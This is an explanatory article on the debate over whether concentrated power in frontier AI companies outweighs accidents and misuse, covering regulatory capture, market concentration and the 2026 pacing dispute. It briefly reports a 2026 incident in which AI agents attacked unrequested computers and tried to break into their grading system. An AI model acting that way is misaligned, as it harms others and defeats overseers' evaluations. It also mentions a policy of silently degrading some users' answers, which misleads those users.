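# Is concentrated power in AI companies a greater danger than AI accidents or misuse?

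## The dispute and its terms

The debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns several dangers. AI systems might cause a catastrophe by accident, by acting in ways nobody intended. People might use them deliberately to do great harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. AI might also give the few companies that build it more power than anyone else can check. Some critics of the companies hold that this concentrated power is the greatest danger, and that warnings about accidents and misuse help bring it about. Others say the real harm comes from AI that already helps decide who gets benefits, care, jobs or liberty.

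Much of the argument is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier company. The term doesn't cover a firm that sells a program for reading X-rays.

The dispute took its present form on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech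 industry* (2026).

Critics replied that the companies were asking for a protected market. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wished, but not to ask the government to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the right were suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. When Amodei took his proposals to Congress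 again at the end of November, they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The charge is much older than the essay. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be treated as a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed it.

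Press coverage focused on the executives, and within days commentators suggested that the statement was public relations or an attempt to steer future regulation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected that the people raising the alarm had themselves put billions of dollars into the companies. Human Rights Watch, among others, thought scientists should address the known risks of AI rather than speculative ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias and misinformation as urgent too.

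The suspicion fits some signatories much better than others. A company head who signs may hope for favorable rules, but it is hard to see what market position the philosopher Daniel Dennett or the security expert Bruce Schneier stood to gain. The text was a single sentence with no mechanism or remedy, so people with very different politics could sign it, and critics were free to suppose that the remedy would be whatever suited the largest companies.

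### What the words mean

People on different sides of this dispute use the same words for different things, so it is worth fixing them.

An accident is harm caused by an AI system doing something that neither its developer nor its user intended. The term includes loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, though he grants that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

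Misuse is harm from people deliberately using AI for bad ends, as when a criminal has a model write code to attack a hospital's computers. Misuse and loss of control need different defences. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether a model helps someone build a weapon depends on the safeguards around it and on how its developer tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

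Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. An engineered pandemic would count, unlike a chatbot's bad advice to one patient. The term describes the size of a harm, whatever its cause, so accidents and abuses of power can each be trivial or catastrophic.

A consequential decision has large effects on a person's life, such as one about benefits, credit, work, medical care or liberty. Suppose a state agency uses software to set how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, and the software cuts the hours by half. This is not obviously an accident, since the agency may have wanted to spend less, or misuse, since it may have acted lawfully and in good faith. Discussions that recognise only accidents and misuse tend to leave out harms of this kind, which is one of their critics' complaints.

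Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations gain control over others who cannot check it. It may be economic, as when every hospital in a country depends on one company's model and must accept that company's terms. It may be political, as when a ruler uses AI systems that will carry out unlawful orders to replace officials who might refuse. Market concentration is narrower. It means that a few firms hold most of an industry's sales, capital or computing power. Two manufacturers, for example, build most of the world's large passenger jets without governing anyone. Evidence that the AI industry is concentrated is therefore relevant to the fear about power, but showing that this market concentration leads to concentrated power requires further argument.

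An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, such as OpenAI, as opposed to a start-up trying to enter it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own efforts, turns rules or regulators away from the public interest and toward its own. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline), according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). This definition excludes rules that favor large firms without any effort on their part. For example, a safety test that costs every developer the same amount will burden a small firm more than a large one, even if no large firm ever lobbied for it. The effect on the market might resemble that of capture, but the history, and perhaps the remedy, would be different.

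An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases such models. They are relevant to concentrated power because they spread capability beyond a few companies, and to accidents and misuse because nobody can recall a model once it is released.

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. For example, a company might delay training a stronger model until outside evaluators had confirmed the safeguards on its current one. If two rivals agreed to do this together, they might break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An antitrust waiver is a legal exemption that would let them coordinate. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic,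 OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

Finally, the distraction argument is the claim that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to harms AI causes now. An example would be a legislature that spent its only AI hearings of the year on systems escaping human control and never considered a bill on hiring software.

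### Three separate claims

Critics of the AI companies usually make a single accusation that combines at least three claims. The motive claim is that people who issue warnings about AI do so to gain money, influence or favourable rules. The effect claim is that the warnings, or the rules they justify, concentrate power regardless of anyone's intent. The size claim is that concentrated power does more harm than accidents or misuse.

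Sacks's response in September shows how easily questions of motive and effect merge. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz). This makes some sense as a test of motive, since people who believe their own warnings should be willing to give something up for them. But it is unreliable, because a sincere company could still refuse to slow down alone if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it. We would also learn little about effect from the result, since companies that slowed down together out of real fear might still end up with a market that nobody else could enter.

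A few days later Sacks went further and suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the new wave of concern, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). This is about the strongest version of the claim about motives, but even if it were true, one would still have to examine the proposed rules to see whom they favour.

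In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) comes close to asserting the effect claim without the motive claim. He writes that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but argues that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. The company wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so that the burden of change falls on its competitors. Karpf does think Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, but his main objection would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely good.

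In the opposite case, the motive claim is true and the effect claim is false. For example, a company might exaggerate the danger of its models because investors like to hear that a product is powerful, while legislators ignore its warnings and the market stays the same.

The size claim can also hold by itself. In a world with no safety rules, a company could come to dominate a country's economy and then its politics simply by building the best model first. Concentrated power would then have turned out to be the worst danger, even though the warnings about accidents may have been honest. The effect claim can also be true while the size claim is false. Safety rules might leave three firms in control of the market, causing customers to overpay for decades, but also prevent an engineered pandemic that would have killed millions.

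None of the three claims shows whether the warnings are correct. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A firm's financial interest is a reason to give its own word less weight and to look for evidence from people who have nothing to sell.

The claims also require different kinds of evidence. One would test the claim about motive by looking at what companies do when caution costs them money, and the claim about effect by looking at which companies enter and leave a market once a rule is in force. The claim about size is the hardest to test because it requires a common measure for harms that have already happened and harms that may never happen.

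### Who holds what

Four broad positions recur in the debate, though plenty of people hold parts of more than one.

Many safety researchers, of whom Hinton is probably the best known, put accidents and misuse first. They argue that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that some possible failures would be irreversible. People can hold this view and still be critical of the companies. Many who hold it regard commercial competition as the main reason a developer would cut corners, and Amodei himself says that a race driven by commercial incentives makes the risks more acute.

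The critics of capture share a suspicion of the large companies but agree on little else. The free-market critics include Sacks, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. They think talk of catastrophe is overblown and that a system of government approvals would protect incumbents from start-ups and open-weight models. Constantin reports that Sacks would rely instead on market pressure and product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products cause. The motive claim can fairly be applied to these critics too, because Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors and LeCun long worked for a company with its own reasons to resist a slowdown.

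The antimonopoly side includes the writer Matt Stoller and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. They want more government action against the companies, while the free-market critics want less. Hanley and Rao (2026) argue in the antimonopoly tradition in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure talks on AI safety, so they object to the exemption, not to companies discussing safety.

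Another group of critics, including Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, puts present harms first. They point to biased or careless automated decisions and the treatment of workers, and they regard much of what companies say about the power of AI as hype. The distraction argument comes mostly from this group. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarizes it as the claim that concern about extinction draws money, talented students and regulators' attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, and helps the companies responsible recruit staff. Some safety researchers reply that the supposed imbalance of resources does not exist. Others say it is futile to work only on present harms when uncontrollable systems may be on the way.

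The remaining position gets less public attention. Some safety researchers, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, rank concentrated power among the worst risks from AI. Unlike Gebru and Bender, they accept that AI may soon become extraordinarily capable, so they fear what a small group controlling it could do, up to taking over a state. Their argument does not depend on the warnings about accidents being insincere.

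This last group does not fit easily into a debate between two camps, one worried about the present and the other about the future. Bristow and colleagues argue that this division was always a caricature, since both supposed camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability and support many of the same policies. They say many questions cut across the divide, including whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic.

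They do find real differences, including academic culture and beliefs about how much developers can do to change the effects of AI. Two other differences directly affect how people rank the dangers. The first is a forecast of how likely people are to build AI systems they cannot control. The second is a value judgment about whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or give priority to those who are worst off now. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is close to impossible will put present harms first under almost any set of values, but someone who thinks it fairly likely might do the same because they believe people already suffering have the stronger claim. No evidence about the capabilities of AI would be enough to change that second person's mind.

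## How concentrated frontier AI is

The fear of concentrated power starts with how few companies build frontier AI. The degree of concentration depends on which part of the industry is measured. Building a frontier model requires chips, data centres and investors' money, and some of these are controlled by far fewer organisations than others.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of the firms in a market. Suppose four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so this one is well above the threshold.

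Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. In the example, the biggest firm has 40% of the market but contributes more than half of the index. Mergers also raise the index. If the two smallest firms combined, their joint share of 30% would contribute 900 points instead of 500, and the index would rise to 3,400.

To calculate the index one must first decide what the market is, and for frontier AI that decision settles much of the answer.

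### Computing power and chips

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train models and to answer users' requests. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the compute that five frontier developers used in December 2025. The index in the table is calculated from those figures as if the five developers were the whole market.

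| Developer | H100 equivalents (thousands) | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100 | 2,219 |

A score of about 2,200 counts as highly concentrated, but so does any score for a market of five firms, because even equal shares of 20% give 2,000. Most of the score therefore comes from counting only these five. The estimates are also rough. OpenAI's true figure could be from 1.25 to 2.2 million and Google DeepMind's from 1 to 2.5 million, so either could have been ahead.

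The five developers look less dominant if the market is defined as all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million. By this definition, the five developers use under 40% of the total and contribute only a little over 300 points to the index. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or other products at Google and Meta. The broad definition seems right for judging whether a hospital or a university can get any compute at all, while the narrow one seems right for judging who can train the strongest model.

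OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. The owners are mostly "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If the other four split their 46% evenly, the index for ownership would be about 1,150, plus a little for the smaller owners. That is below the official line, though the five companies' combined share is rising.

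The index is based on market shares, which don't show the ties between these companies. Google rents compute to Anthropic while competing with it. SpaceX, which owns a rival laboratory, rents capacity to both of them. A supplier that competes with its customers could charge them more or favour its own models.

The chips come from even fewer companies. Google relies mainly on chips of its own design, but Nvidia supplies most of the AI compute that the other hyperscalers have bought. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced chips for both Google and Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that, according to Nvidia's disclosures, four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. A new developer therefore has to compete with a few very large buyers for chips from one dominant seller.

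### Investment and revenue

KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) supports the claim, made in the debate, that three companies took about 84% of the money in the ten largest venture capital deals of early 2026. It lists ten first-quarter rounds of at least $2 billion, worth just over $206 billion together. OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion. KPMG doesn't give the percentage, but these three rounds total $172.6 billion, or 84%. The data firm CB Insights puts xAI's round at only $7.5 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Hits Record Highs in Q1 2026 as AI Dominance Continues* (2026). Using that figure in KPMG's list would lower the share only to about 83%.

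The statistic's weakness is that it measures the three companies' share of only the ten largest deals, leaving out more than 8,400 others that investors made that quarter. The companies took 52% of all venture investment worldwide, which is still remarkable.

The quarter was also exceptional. US venture investment reached $267.2 billion, and five deals made up 73.2% of it, according to the first-quarter *Venture Monitor* (2026) from the data company PitchBook and NVCA, the American venture investors' association. By the third quarter the US total had fallen to $98.4 billion. AI companies still took 82.7% of the year's investment through September (NVCA, 2026), but that is a broad category. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that AI's worldwide share in the third quarter was almost two thirds, and that some of it went to newer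 companies ("a new cohort") as well as the famous ones.

Start-ups are appearing at a record pace. The second-quarter edition of PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) estimates that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture money in the first half of 2026. One reason it gives is that founders can build on an existing model without training their own. The number of AI start-ups is therefore a poor guide to concentration at the frontier, because thousands of firms can compete to sell legal or medical software while depending on the same three or four model suppliers.

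Revenue would be a better measure than investment, since it reflects what customers choose, but comparable figures are scarce. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). One company's revenue doesn't give its market share, but growth that fast suggests that positions in this market are far from settled. In May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion. Both companies have filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and listed companies must publish accounts, so it should become easier to calculate an index for revenue.

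### The most capable models

Competition looks strongest among the finished models. Epoch AI (2026) combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159, 157, 156 and 155. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The uncertainty ranges of all five scores overlap. For comparison, about 8 points separated OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later.

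A customer unhappy with one of these companies could therefore switch to another and lose little. Newcomers have also reached the frontier, including Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI, founded in 2023. But xAI needed tens of billions of dollars to get there and has since become part of SpaceX.

Open-weight models matter more to the argument about power, but there is some dispute about how far they trail the best closed models. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from about three in October 2025. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag, with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

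Other tests show longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October, and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. When Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

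Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A lag of six to ten months therefore seems more likely than three or four, at least for difficult work.

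All of these comparisons concern released models. Kahn reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back a model, Astra, that it considered a critical cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules. Someone inside a frontier company may therefore be further ahead of the public than any published lag implies.

Even by the longer estimates, the leaders hold a monopoly on any particular ability only briefly. In January 2025 Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. It later found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within about a year. A company can charge a high price for the newest abilities, but it will struggle to keep doing so once a free model can do the same work. This rapid catch-up is a weaker protection against concentrated power when being first matters, as in finding a flaw in a rival's computers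 before the rival repairs it.

### What concentrates the industry without regulation

The AI industry became this concentrated under little regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to comply with more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn, who repeats the remark, adds that a 2025 California law has made it less true there, but that it still holds at the federal level. Compliance costs and lobbying may increase concentration later, but they don't explain the present figures.

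The most obvious reason frontier AI is concentrated is the cost of training. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. A developer pays most of this before it has any customers, and the amount doesn't depend on how many it gets. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, a company with 500 million users must recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million users must recover $500. The larger company can charge less and still have more left over for its next model.

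This advantage is smaller than in ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing, because every answer from an AI model uses compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about equally to research and to serving users. Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of it on the capabilities index with about an eleventh of the training compute. The cost of training helps protect a company's lead but does little to stop imitators from following a few months behind.

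Scarce chips make the cost problem worse, since a newcomer with money may still have to wait for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, yet demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies that signed large contracts early have an advantage that a later entrant can't simply buy. Skilled researchers are scarce as well. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski observes that many of the best are gathering in a few closed laboratories, which also have the largest clusters of chips.

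User data may help the leaders too. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see which tasks its model fails at and train the next one to do them better. The size of this advantage is unclear, but Anthropic began in 2021 without any users and still caught up, so the advantage can be overcome.

If a laboratory's best model speeds up research on the next one, and the laboratory keeps that model to itself, a small lead might grow where it would once have shrunk. A six-month lag would also mean a larger gap in ability, because each month would bring more progress. The open-weight lag on Epoch AI's index has grown by only about a month since October 2025, which is too little to show that this is happening.

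In August 2026, Amodei wrote that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much compute, Kahn reports. He thought open models were only a partial answer, since they also need compute, but he denied that only one or a few companies would be left. In an interview that February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that came "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026).

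### From market share to political power

A large market share lets a company raise its prices, but to have political power it must also be able to make people or governments do things they would otherwise refuse to do. It can gain this ability if they depend on its products. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Partly in response, the British government began to assess how much losing American models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises. The US government held the power in that case more than Anthropic did, but the power existed because Britain had no equal domestic substitute.

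Companies that control access to frontier AI can also, in effect, make rules about its use. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could worsen a model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing system. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make that decision. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, so outside pressure still worked.

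Money is a third link. Angelo notes that Amodei warned in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would buy. Competition does little to prevent this, since several rival companies can all make their owners immensely rich. It does more to reduce dependence, because one supplier can't easily coerce a hospital or ministry that can choose among four good models, unless the suppliers act together or answer to the same government.

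## How safety rules can protect established companies

Safety rules could make frontier AI more concentrated, though they did not cause its current concentration. Economists have argued since the 1970s that rules meant to protect the public often protect the regulated firms instead, and critics of the AI companies draw on that work. The mechanism is plausible, and there are now several years of evidence on whether AI companies have used it.

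### Why an industry might want regulation

The classic source for this idea is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for its benefit, not mainly to protect the public as many people assumed. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but economists have associated the idea with him ever since.

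Stigler started from the fact that a government, unlike a company, can force people to do things. An industry might want to use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought an industry would usually rather keep out competitors than receive cash, because new companies would enter and share any subsidy. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He argued that refiners wanted the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

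Stigler also tried to test the theory. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. If the limits were meant only to protect roads, they should have depended only on road quality. He found that states also allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results are consistent with lobbying by farmers and railways but don't prove it. The railways' influence was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

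Part of Stigler's article fits badly with the charge against the AI companies. He thought that politics tends to favour the smaller firms within a regulated industry, because their political strength exceeds their share of output. Under the oil quota, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. His theory predicts that regulation will protect the whole industry from outside competition, which is different from giving its largest firms an advantage.

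Later economists have softened the thesis. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the university's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler overclaims. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions. For example, large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine works, by a wide margin, than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American banking reform, was supposed to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

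### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory doesn't explain why voters put up with rules that cost them money. The economist Bruce Yandle developed an answer after joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that many regulators already understood economics, and that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates his answer with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for a day.

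The bootleggers and the Baptists don't need to meet or agree on anything, and the Baptists may be entirely sincere. Yandle thought such alliances succeed best where the public has a real concern, such as alcohol.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. In the version on the website of his firm, a16z, he adds that the bootleggers usually win. He cites Dodd-Frank as an example, arguing that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 have since grown much larger. A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected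 cartel". Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* that his firm's spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that one should also consider their arguments. But he says that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", which makes them bootleggers as well. By that standard he is a bootlegger too, since his firm invests in start-ups and he sat on the board of Meta, which was then releasing open-weight models. The opponents of a rule can also include both Baptists, such as programmers who believe in free software, and bootleggers.

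More recent versions of the charge focus on Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner by the consultant Eric Miller, argues that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could never staff a complex compliance programme.

### How a compliance cost falls on large and small firms

Suppose a safety law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to run tests, hire auditors and keep records, at a cost of $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million, which would probably close or never start.

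Legislators can avoid this by exempting small firms. For example, a law could apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the threshold California chose for one of its laws.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone (% of revenue) | Cost with a $500 million threshold (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40 | 0 |
| $400 million | 5 | 0 |
| $600 million | 3.3 | 3.3 |
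| $2 billion | 1 | 1 |
| $20 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The threshold removes the burden from the start-up. The heaviest burden falls on a medium-sized company that has just crossed it, which may be the most likely to challenge the leaders. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to stop growing. If it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it earns $98 million on revenue of $490 million. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it must pay the $20 million, and it won't earn $98 million again until its revenue reaches $590 million. Phasing in the duties would remove most of this problem.

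For frontier developers, though, $20 million is a small sum at any point in the table. It would add 0.4% to the costs of a company that spends $5 billion to develop a model. The expense of training keeps out far more competitors than the law would. A compliance cost matters much more if it applies to companies that cheaply adapt somebody else's model, because it could exceed all their other costs combined.

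Safety rules can impose burdens other than direct expenses. A rule that delays each release by three months hurts a newcomer with no other product more than it hurts an established company, which can keep selling its old model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can easily meet a requirement to be able to shut it down, but a company that has published the model's parameters cannot. An established company may also face no extra cost if the law requires what it already does, which was Karpf's complaint about Anthropic's proposals.

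### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

Some evidence from another industry suggests that a law can favour large firms without anyone planning it. On 25 May 2018, the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the law affected companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

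A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index had risen by 17% for the whole market, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising, the largest category. Both indices were still very low, partly because a website can use many suppliers at once.

The gains went to Google and Facebook. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google. When Johnson and colleagues excluded Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining suppliers fell slightly. Concentration rose by about as much on sites without a pop-up asking visitors for consent, so the increase apparently didn't come from visitors agreeing more readily to share data with famous companies. The websites themselves were choosing the large suppliers, perhaps because these offered better products or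 seemed legally safer.

This works differently from the $20 million bill. An example in AI would be a hospital that chose the best-known company's model because it feared being sued, even though a start-up's model was as good and had passed the same tests.

By the end of 2018, however, the index for the whole market was back where it had started, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The 2023 journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same pattern. The recovery is hard to interpret because the market was growing anyway and there was no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. A strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect. The study supports the claim that regulation can increase concentration, but it gives little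 reason to expect the increase to be large or permanent.

### What would prove capture

In 2013, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a definition of regulatory capture that requires a change "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Under that definition, an unintended side effect such as Google's gain from the GDPR doesn't count.

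Carpenter and Moss (2013), in their *Introduction* to a volume on preventing regulatory capture, set a demanding standard for proving it. An accuser must first say what the public interest would require, specifically enough that someone could dispute it, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. The accuser must also provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly caused much of the shift. Showing that a company profits from a rule does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

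The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking at the purposes written into statutes and asking whether special interests have moved policy away from them. He also treats capture as a matter of degree. It is weak when an industry has made a rule less useful but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the rule or start again. Critics of AI regulation often conclude from a suspicion of capture that there should be no regulation, but that would follow only if the capture were strong.

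Research on capture has often fallen short of this standard. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence "an open secret in the field". The political scientist Philip Wallach is even more sceptical. According to Democracy Journal (2015), he thinks an accusation of capture spares the accuser from showing why a policy is bad, since anyone who defends it is assumed to be a tool of special interests.

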